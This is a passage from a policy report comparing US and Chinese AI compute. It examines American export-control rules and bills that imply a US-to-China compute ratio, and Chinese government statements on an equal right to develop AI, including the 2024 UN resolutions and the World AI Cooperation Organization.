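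If the United States held 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the basic quota allowed another country one chip for every 320 American ones. In practice the quotas were much looser, because chips going to companies with verified security would not count against the host country's quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). One such company could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the quota of the country it operated in.

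The framework also limited where the largest cloud companies could put their chips. A company from the United States or an allied country could apply for a status that let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without separate licences. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, as Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States. An American company with 100 units of compute would therefore have had at least 50 in the United States and at most 7 in India, for example, a ratio of about 7:1. The match with the national baseline of 7:1 is a coincidence, because China was not eligible for any of those 7 units.

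The framework set no ratio for China. It aimed to block all legal sales of advanced chips to the country, so the resulting gap would have depended on what China could make or smuggle. The quotas for other countries served partly to stop chips from reaching China through them and partly to keep "frontier training at home", as the White House put it.

BIS never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal rescission came in November 2026. Until then, the most detailed compute quotas any government had written remained in the regulations but had no effect.

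### Moolenaar's ten per cent

The framework limited China by refusing it chips, so nobody had to specify how much total compute China should be allowed. Moolenaar did so in his letter of 25 August 2025 to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, which his committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), published. The letter proposed two limits to be used together.

The first limit concerned the quality of each chip. The United States had tended to base its threshold on its own best products, for example by allowing China the fourth-best American chip. Moolenaar wanted to base it on Chinese products instead, and to sell China only chips slightly better than the best it could make in commercial quantities. Under the second limit, BIS would approve or refuse licences so as to keep China's total compute at or below 10% of the American total. He thought this limit necessary because a country could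 gather a great deal of compute by buying large numbers of permitted chips.

The House Select Committee on China announced the letter in *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, which presented the 10% limit as a way to secure enduring US AI dominance. This is the closest anyone in Congress or the administration has come to giving dominance a number. Moolenaar treated ten to one as a minimum rather than a target, since he also wrote that the gap should be "overwhelming and ever-widening".

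Moolenaar probably believed that the 10% limit left plenty of room for sales. He cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and he put American companies' deployments that year at around 14 million. Huawei's output would then be about 1.4% of the American number. But China is already over the limit according to later estimates, with about 14% of the American amount based on the October 2026 shares.

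Whether China is over the limit depends on whether smuggled chips count. The letter defines China's aggregate as the chips it produces plus the "chips sold into China", and does not mention smuggling. On the illustrative figures for the end of 2025, China had 2 million H100-equivalents to America's 16 million, or 12.5%. If a third of the Chinese total was smuggled and BIS left those chips out, the figure would fall to about 8%, and licensing could continue. Counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise it again. Moolenaar did not include them in his total, though he wanted to hold rented chips to the same quality threshold as exported ones.

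The letter endorses Lutnick's June 2025 goal of keeping more than 50% of global AI compute in the United States. This is a very weak limit on China. If the United States had half of the world's compute and other countries kept their current 18%, China could hold 32%, a ratio of 1.6:1. Lutnick was talking about where companies build data centres and may not have been thinking of China. But his is the only figure a cabinet member has given for the country's total compute, and the current American share is well above 50%.

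### The SCALE Act

Moolenaar turned the letter into a bill in April 2026. Most of the attention went to its limit on individual chips. The United States would refuse to export any chip with more than 110% of the performance of the best one that its adversaries can make at scale. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, a Chinese chip counts as made at scale only if it is in sustained production and meets at least 25% of the yearly demand for AI hardware among all the companies and agencies the bill covers. If no chip passes that test, the government must refuse every application.

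Because the test compares production with demand, it becomes harder to pass as Chinese companies want more compute. If they wanted 4 million H200-equivalents in a year, a single Huawei model would have to supply 1 million of them. Epoch AI expects all of Huawei's models together to supply about 880,000 in 2026. At that level of demand, the 110% limit would not apply and the bill would amount to a ban.

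The bill also kept a limit on the total and made it stricter. BIS would presume refusal of any licence that would take "adversary AI hardware" above 5% of the hardware located in the United States for use there. That is a ratio of 20:1, twice what Moolenaar had asked for eight months earlier. The definition is also broader, combining China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and other embargoed countries, and including chips elsewhere that their companies can use remotely. China alone would therefore have to stay somewhat below 5% of the American amount.

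Based on the October 2026 shares, China has nearly three times the compute the bill would allow. Until its share fell below the limit, BIS would refuse every application by default, however weak the chip. That could happen fairly soon, because the limit rises with American compute. If American compute grew at the recent world rate of 3.3 times a year and China added nothing, China would drop below 5% in about ten months. It would take longer if China also added compute, as it almost certainly would.

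For anyone trying to negotiate a cap, the reporting requirements may matter more than the limits. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence would have to publish measures of Chinese AI hardware, with a classified annex for whatever they could not release. After each update they would report to Congress on:

- the AI hardware installed in each country of concern, by quarter, with domestic and imported chips listed separately;
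- the hardware that those countries' companies own or control elsewhere;
- the hardware they can legally use by remote access;
- the sum of all three as a percentage of the hardware in the United States.

The last item is an inverted compute ratio. It would give the Chinese government an American count to dispute, if it wanted to. But the bill's method is not neutral, because it counts Chinese compute by location, ownership and use, and American compute only by location. An American-owned data centre in Ireland, for example, would not count as American.

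The bill is also the only one of these texts that mentions parity. Under it, US policy would be to prevent any adversary from gathering a quantity of AI hardware "that approaches parity" with the United States. The announcement from the House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), also gives denying parity as a purpose.

### The January 2026 rule and the H200

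By the time Moolenaar introduced his bill, BIS had already moved in the other direction by loosening its export policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fit within those limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

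To qualify for this review, an exporter must certify that the sale will not cause delays for American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce equal or better chips for them. It must also certify that the buyer will screen its remote users and that a laboratory in the United States will test each shipment. The testing also lets the government take a share of the revenue, because the chips enter the country on their way from Taiwan and are subject to a 25% import tariff, which Trump imposed the day after BIS issued the rule.

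The applicant must certify that the total TPP of a given chip exported to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from when the chip first went on sale to American customers until the date of the application.

In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips this would allow China to buy. They began with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips by the end of 2025, and judged that about 2 million of these were H200s. They assumed that 85% of the H200s had gone to the United States, because it had roughly that share of the world's compute outside China. That makes 1.7 million American H200s, and half of that is 850,000 for China. Adding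 AMD's chip brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. If the administration also licensed every older chip that the rule covers, including the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million.

CNAS described the 900,000 permitted sales as over twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026, which it estimated at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Epoch AI later estimated 880,000 for Huawei alone, so the permitted sales would roughly match Chinese production, which would still be a very large addition.

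The H200 is a small part of American compute, so the 50% cap is not an official statement that the United States can accept a 2:1 ratio. The 1.7 million H200s in the CNAS estimate are about a tenth of the 16 million H100-equivalents that the United States may have held at the end of 2025. The table shows how the permitted sales would change the national ratio if everything else stayed the same.

| Case, in millions of H200-equivalents | United States | China | Ratio |
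|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, before any sales | 16 | 2 | 8:1 |
| China buys 850,000 H200s | 16 | 2.85 | 5.6:1 |
| China buys every chip the rule covers, up to the cap | 16 | 4.3 | 3.7:1 |
| China buys half as much of every American chip, Blackwell included | 16 | 10 | 1.6:1 |

Only the last case brings the national ratio near 2:1, and it would require BIS to apply the cap to every chip American customers buy. CNAS worries about this kind of extension because chipmakers will ask to sell the next generation on the same terms.

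Other things would change too. American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips, so the American total of H200s has levelled off, and so has the Chinese allowance, which depends on it. If American compute tripled in a year, to 48 million, while China bought its 850,000 H200s and Huawei made another 880,000, China would have about 3.7 million and the ratio would rise to 13:1, leaving smuggling aside. Egan and Sanders accept that the American lead would widen if exports to China stayed fixed while American compute kept tripling, but they think the sales would still do harm.

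The cap also does not guarantee a 2:1 ratio in yearly H200 sales. Because the count goes back to the chip's launch, China could buy its whole allowance in a year when American customers bought hardly any H200s, and receive far more than the United States that year.

Actual exports could also stay well below the cap. BIS can refuse any application, and the factory-capacity condition would be very hard to meet if officials took it literally. TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging as Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had said that advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. An exporter probably could not sell hundreds of thousands of H200s to China without using capacity that American customers wanted. CNAS therefore treats the rule as a statement of current policy that the administration can change or exceed when it likes.

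The rule's introduction also contains a phrase that would give a negotiator only weak support for 1:1. BIS wrote that the conditions should ensure that the buyer's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which, taken alone, would permit anything up to parity. But the sentence is about avoiding harm to national security, and the same introduction refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

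### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

All of these limits except the SCALE Act's could miss compute that Chinese companies rent. Export controls did not cover rentals because BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network is a service, and that no export takes place when the customer never receives the hardware or the code. The law firm Wiley Rein explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

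BIS narrowed that gap with a rule in November 2026. In a press release, BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre when the exporter knows that the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

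A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200s but only about 200 of its GB300s, because TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest score. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from many separate data centres, but it would have needed nearly 900 data centres to reach 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

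BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published in the Federal Register. Press accounts disagree about the date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days, but that is the grace period for data centres that were already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

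The same document formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of quotas. It also brings back licensing for advanced chips going to five countries the rule had covered (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The new licensing requirement sets no quotas and exempts companies that have American headquarters.

The November rule affects the gap between the ratio by use and the ratio by location, but does not itself imply a national ratio. In the earlier example, where Chinese companies rent 3% of the world's compute in Malaysia, strict enforcement would raise the ratio by use from 5.5:1 most of the way back to 7.2:1. It is unclear how strict enforcement will be, because BIS will review applications case by case and has not said how many it expects to approve. The rule does not seem to cover rentals inside the United States, since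 a chip that never leaves the country needs no export licence.

### Half, a tenth or a twentieth

| Measure | What it limits | Figure | Status | US:China ratio it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Chips in most non-allied countries | 790,000,000 TPP per country | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | None; China had no quota |
| Lutnick's goal, June 2025 | The US share of world compute | Over 50% | Stated aim | As low as 1.6:1 |
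| Moolenaar's letter, August 2025 | China's total compute | 10% of the US total | Proposal | 10:1 |
| BIS rule on the H200, January 2026 | Sales to China of each eligible chip | 50% of shipments to US customers | In force since 15 January 2026 | 2:1 for that chip, none for the country |
| SCALE Act, April 2026 | Performance of each chip; adversaries' total compute | 110% of the best chip adversaries make at scale; 5% of the US total | Bill | At least 20:1 |
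| BIS rule on remote access, November 2026 | Compute that overseas data centres supply to Chinese companies | 12,000,000 TPP before a licence is needed | In force since 19 November 2026 | None |

None of these measures limits American compute. Where they set an allowance for China, it is a share of American compute, so it rises slightly when an American company builds a data centre. A compute cap would be a different kind of commitment because it would also limit the United States. The measures do not entitle China to buy anything, since even a sale within every limit needs a licence, which BIS may refuse.

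The clearest conflict is between Congress and the executive branch. The two figures that set a national ratio, 10:1 and 20:1, both come from Moolenaar, and both exceed the present baseline. The two rules in force set no national ratio, so an administration could agree to a cap at 7:1, or well below it, without breaking any BIS rule. But it would have to explain to Moolenaar why China should keep more than he thinks safe.

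Moolenaar's proposals conflict in a second way. He wants American companies to dominate the Chinese market, and the SCALE Act refers to "crowding out" Chinese chipmakers with American hardware, but the limit on China's total compute works against this. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has made three for itself. Under a 5% limit, American companies may supply two more, but none once China has made five. The limit would therefore drive American sellers out of the market just as their Chinese rivals became able to fill it.

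Moolenaar wants some sales because they would give the United States influence. A Chinese laboratory that builds on American chips depends on the United States for replacements and upgrades, which Washington can threaten to withhold. He argues that China gains little capability in exchange if the chips are only slightly better than Huawei's. In 2025 he made a similar argument for renting chips to Chinese customers, because a cloud provider can check who they are, keep records of their work and stop them from training frontier models.

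The argument is much weaker for the H200, which is far better than most Chinese chips. CNAS notes that Chinese AI companies name the shortage of chips as their main obstacle, so selling them good chips removes that obstacle. The safeguards rely on Chinese companies to report their own customers, even where Chinese law requires those companies to help the armed forces. CNAS also cites a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. With enough American chips, China could also build data centres abroad and compete with American companies for the customers that the AI Action Plan is meant to win.

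Even if Beijing stopped discouraging purchases, a buyer would be dependent only until it had the chips it needed. Washington can block future sales but cannot take back chips already sold, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer within hours. If influence were the main aim, one would expect the administration to be more relaxed about renting chips than about selling them, but in 2026 it made them easier to sell to China and harder to rent.

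## What does the Chinese government say about the right to develop AI?

The Chinese government says publicly that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. It therefore rejects the idea that Washington should decide how much computing power China has, a question American officials have debated. Xi Jinping put this position forward in October 2023, and Chinese officials have repeated it since, though they softened it at the United Nations and left it out of one major plan.

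### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the 2023 Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, held in Beijing on 17 and 18 October. The forum brings together countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme, so much of his audience came from the developing world. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang (2023), asked the secretary-general to circulate the text to the General Assembly. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips on 17 October, the day the forum opened, mainly to stop Nvidia from selling China chips it had slowed just enough to comply with the first rules. Chinese officials had probably finished the Initiative by then, but the earlier controls had already been in force for a year.

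The central principle of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version, is that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. Small and poor countries have the most at stake in the mention of size and strength. The reference to social systems matters most to China because it rules out treating a one-party state differently from a democracy.

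The Chinese text is slightly firmer than the English. In 中国网信网's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), the version on the website of China's internet regulator, countries "have" (都有) the right, where the English has "should have". The word for "equal" is also placed differently. The phrase 平等发展和利用人工智能的权利 literally means a right to develop and use AI equally. This usually means "on an equal footing", although someone could cite it to claim an equal amount of compute.

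The government then opposes drawing ideological lines or forming "exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. It also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers and disrupt the supply chain. At the UN, "unilateral coercive measures" usually means sanctions that a country imposes without the Security Council's authority. American export controls are the obvious target, although the text mentions neither the United States nor chips.

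In Chinese, both of these sentences include 恶意 ("maliciously"), which the English omits. This makes the Chinese version harsher about motives but narrower in scope, since a government that restricted exports for safety reasons could deny acting maliciously. The word "unilateral" narrows the objection in both languages. A compute cap that China had negotiated and signed would not be unilateral, so Beijing could accept one without contradicting this part of the Initiative.

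Near the end of the document, in a passage about giving developing countries more say, the government again calls for equality, this time as "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" in developing and governing AI. The Chinese formula, 权利平等、机会平等、规则平等, predates the debate over AI. The Communist Party used the same words in 2013 when it promised private companies the same treatment as state-owned ones, and people did not understand that as a promise to make the companies equal in size.

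The rest of the Initiative leaves more room for limits on AI than the equality clauses suggest. It puts "equal emphasis on development and security", calls for AI to always remain under human control, and proposes testing systems according to their level of risk. It also supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, an idea the Trump administration later rejected outright. But it says governments should decide by consensus and move gradually. This would be compatible with a limit on compute that China agreed to, but hardly with one that other countries drew up first and then presented to Beijing.

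### Two resolutions at the UN

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China. Each country co-sponsored the other's. Both are non-binding and cover only civilian AI.

The American text came first. In March, 55 countries submitted the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). They included most US allies, as well as Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The Assembly's catalogue lists China, India and dozens of other countries as later sponsors. The resolution had 123 co-sponsors when the Assembly adopted it on 21 March, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

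The March resolution refers to "equitable access" to the benefits of AI and does not mention an equal right to develop it. An equitable share is a fair one, but it could still be small. A country could also get the benefits of AI by buying American products, without developing any AI itself. The resolution calls on governments to help developing countries "harness data and compute resources", but technology transfer would be "on mutually agreed terms", so companies could refuse to share their technology.

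China introduced its own resolution on 1 July on behalf of a group of 19 countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said China had held four rounds of consultations and accepted other members' reasonable suggestions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *97th plenary meeting* (2024). The United States, Britain, Japan and most European Union countries co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

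China seems to have lost its strongest language in those consultations. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) says that member states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, and that they should respect intellectual property. It drops the earlier references to equal rights, exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures. Instead, it expresses concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI. This is probably a remnant of the clause on coercive measures, because UN texts often describe such measures in those terms. The United States could accept this wording because it considers its export controls lawful.

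The resolution also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day it was adopted, Fu used this phrase to criticize a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier, which would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had co-sponsored the resolution and evidently saw no conflict between it and the rule. The two governments agreed on the wording but not on what it prohibits, and a compute agreement based on "fairness" could have the same problem.

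### The Shanghai Declaration and the plans that followed

Within the week, the Chinese hosts of the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, issued a declaration that returned to the language of rights and needed much less negotiation with Washington. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) calls for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries "without any form of discrimination", and for respect for every country's right to independent development.

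The declaration also calls for "fair distribution of AI infrastructure". Data centres are the main part of that infrastructure, so this is the closest any Chinese text of these years comes to a claim about who should have the world's compute. But the declaration does not define "fair", and the phrase appears in a list of aims for cooperation on research and technology transfer, where it could just as easily mean building more data centres in Africa. Premier Li Qiang was more specific about trade in his speech at the conference, where he urged countries to promote "free trade in equipment" and keep supply chains secure and stable, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024). Equipment would presumably include the chipmaking machines that American controls keep out of Chinese factories.

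Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at the UN on 25 September 2024. In his published speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024), he repeated the call for equal rights, opportunities and rules. He said that countries should not "erect walls, decouple or discriminate", and that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony".

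The plan is modest, with ten actions in five areas: infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety. China promised ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, and had already held one in Shanghai that drew participants from nearly 40 countries. On infrastructure, Wang said only that China was ready to work with other countries to develop it, and he did not offer chips, money or a specific amount of computing time.

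On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its own plan with the goal of unchallenged dominance, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, again at the Shanghai conference. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American standards institute, presents the Chinese plan as building on the 2023 Initiative. But the thirteen points in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) do not include the clause on equal rights or mention hegemony or coercive measures. The nearest equivalent is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

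This may not mean much, because the plan is mostly about practical cooperation and China has not withdrawn the earlier claim. It may also be a matter of presentation, since a mild Chinese plan looked reasonable beside an American one that described AI as a race to be won.

The 2025 plan is the most informative Chinese text on compute. It calls for faster construction of "intelligent computing power" and data centres, with support for the Global South, and for a "unified computing power standard system". The standard was probably meant to help data centres in different countries work together, but it would also give negotiators an agreed unit for setting a cap on compute. The plan also calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". China therefore accepts that some technology is sensitive, which leaves it to argue with Washington over whether advanced chips fall into that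 category.

| Text | Equality | Barriers | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative, October 2023 | Equal rights to develop and use AI; equal rights, opportunities and rules | Opposes exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Mentions only the supply chain |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Equitable access to benefits | Lift obstacles facing developing countries | Help developing countries use compute |
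| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Equal opportunities | Non-discriminatory business environment | Mentions only infrastructure |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Equal rights, opportunities and rules | Avoid technical barriers | Fair distribution of AI infrastructure |
| Wang's speech, September 2024 | Equal rights, opportunities and rules | No walls, decoupling or discrimination | Cooperation on infrastructure |
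| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | No equal-rights clause | Reduce and remove technology barriers | More computing power and data centres; a common standard |

In texts it controlled, China claimed equal rights to develop AI, but it accepted weaker wording when it needed American support. A negotiator could infer that China would sign an agreement without the phrase "equal rights". But the 2024 resolution did not require China to give anything up, and China would find it much harder to leave the phrase out of an agreement that limited its data centres.

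### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at the 2025 conference. Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

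Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in the city. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises its purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists increasing access to AI technologies and services as an aim. None of these published aims involves limiting or dividing compute.

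WAICO's founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Among these countries, only China has a large amount of AI compute, so WAICO could not organise a worldwide cap by itself even if its members wanted one.

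China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that 北京日报 reproduces in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He also said that China would keep working to turn WAICO into a functioning body, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a European report on Chinese standards policy, noted that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the July signings.

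Guo said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and let all countries share the opportunities and benefits of AI. Xi presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. That is a demand for a say in making the rules, which China can satisfy much more easily than a demand for a share of the world's chips.

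The conference did produce some concrete offers. Chinese government departments published a plan for international cooperation in eight areas, including better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a Tsinghua University institute, reports that China also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. China can supply training more easily than hardware because it has few chips to spare.

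### What China wants for itself

At home the government talks much more about leading. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and reach a world-leading level (世界领先水平) overall by 2030, when it would also be 世界主要人工智能创新中心, usually translated as "the world's primary AI innovation centre". The word 主要 can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major world AI innovation centre" is also possible. Neither goal requires China to be ahead of every other country, because several countries can be at a world-leading level.

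The 2017 plan also sets numerical targets, but none measures a lead over the United States. It aimed for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Xinhua puts the 2025 value at over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, so China appears to have passed the target five years early, if officials still count the same companies. China's computing targets are not set relative to the United States either. In October 2023, the month of the Initiative, the industry ministry and five other bodies set a goal of more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, with 35% of it for AI.

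Export controls have made self-reliance a goal in its own right. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to concentrate resources on high-end chips and basic software and to build an AI system that China controls itself. That October, the party's guidance for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several technologies, with integrated circuits listed first, and for an efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It also called for spreading AI throughout the economy under a programme named AI Plus. In August 2025 the State Council had already set that programme a target of reaching more than 90% of potential users with new kinds of AI devices and agents by 2030.

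Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, put a similar emphasis on use at a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026. According to Asia Times, he said that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" and lay in its factories, range of industries and cost-conscious business owners. On this view, China could do well from AI with less compute than the United States. However, Zhu no longer speaks for the government, and the chip targets suggest that officials do not want to rely on his being right.

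China's policy of self-reliance is in some tension with its complaint about export controls. The government objects when the US refuses to sell chips, but discourages Chinese companies from buying the chips the US allows. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can insist on a right it doesn't intend to use. But they suggest that the Chinese government values the principle, and its own chip industry, above getting more compute as quickly as possible.

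### Can a country seek to lead and still claim equality?

The Chinese government's position is that countries may lead in AI but should not block others from developing it. In 2024 Wang objected to countries using AI to maintain hegemony, and in the same speech he described China as an important player in AI. The 2025 plan asks "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries with infrastructure, laboratories and training, which assumes that some countries will be ahead. On this account, all countries have an equal right to develop AI under the same rules, even though some will lead.

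The answer is coherent, but it shows that the claim is limited. If unequal results are acceptable, the present 7:1 ratio is unfair, in China's view, only to the extent that American controls produced it. Beijing would have to show how much of the gap comes from the controls and how much from American companies' larger budgets and earlier start, which it does not try to do in its documents.

China's export controls are harder to reconcile with the principle than its ambitions are. In October 2025 its Commerce Ministry announced new controls on rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. The ministry would have decided case by case whether to approve exports for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. In November it suspended the controls for a year as part of a truce with Washington. China had defended them as lawful measures to protect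 its security, which is how the United States defends its own controls. Because the Chinese text of the Initiative includes the word "maliciously", Beijing can say that its restrictions are prudent and Washington's are hostile, a distinction that other governments have no way to apply because it depends on motive.

### Is the equality language mainly about export controls?

Sceptics can make a good case that China's argument for equal development rights serves its own interests. The Initiative appeared a year after the first broad chip controls and opposes disrupting the supply chain. Li asked for free trade in equipment. Fu used a resolution about poor countries to criticise an American rule on investment in China. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist whom Asia Times quoted in July 2026, listed access to technology and the easing of export controls among the issues China "truly cares about". Chen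 is not an official, but the remark is consistent with what officials have asked for. China has so far given developing countries mostly training, while the specific changes its officials have requested would bring chips, machines and investment to China.

The usual reply is that many developing countries share the complaint, but the evidence from the July 2024 resolution is weaker than it looks. Wang said that 143 countries had co-sponsored it, and took this as proof of their "ardent hope" to participate in AI. The United States was one of the 143, so co-sponsoring the text cannot have meant opposing American export controls. The resolution also describes different problems from China's. Many developing countries lack electricity, internet connections and trained people, and removing every American control would not provide these.

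The export rules themselves provide better evidence. The Diffusion Framework's quotas would have applied to many countries that American controls had never targeted. The five countries for which BIS restored licensing in November 2026 had all co-sponsored China's resolution, and two of them, Brazil and Indonesia, are founding members of WAICO. Because BIS fears diversion to China, a dispute between two larger countries also harms these five.

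China and its partners therefore have overlapping but different interests in the language of equal rights. China wants the controls on itself lifted. Its partners want chips and data centres, preferably without needing Washington's permission. If Beijing accepted a cap that divided most of the world's compute between itself and the United States, it would have to explain to those partners how the cap fit with its position that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have a right to develop AI.

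## Does an equal right to develop AI mean an equal amount of compute?

No official Chinese text specifies how much compute an equal right to develop AI would give a country. The phrase could mean that no country may obstruct another, that the same rules apply to everyone, that poorer countries should get help to reach some minimum capacity, or that every country should have the same amount. China's documents support the first three meanings fairly well and the fourth hardly at all. Beijing could therefore accept less compute than the United States without contradicting its stated position, though it would care a great deal about a treaty's explanation for the gap.

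The claim is still current. In November 2025, China (2025) resubmitted the 2023 Initiative, this time to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. But Xi (2026) left out the equality clause in his keynote speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in July 2026. He called for a "just and equitable" system of governance and warned against creating "new historical injustice in AI". These phrases are even vaguer than the equality clause and are compatible with almost any ratio of compute between countries.

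### Four readings of the equality clause

The sources most clearly support reading the equal right as freedom from obstruction. In the text that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the objection to obstructing other countries comes two sentences after the claim of equal rights. Asia News Network's *AI for good* (2023), a Chinese commentary from the following month, also pairs the two ideas. Under a right of this kind, countries may not block each other's AI development, but they don't have to help with it, and no country is entitled to as much compute as another.

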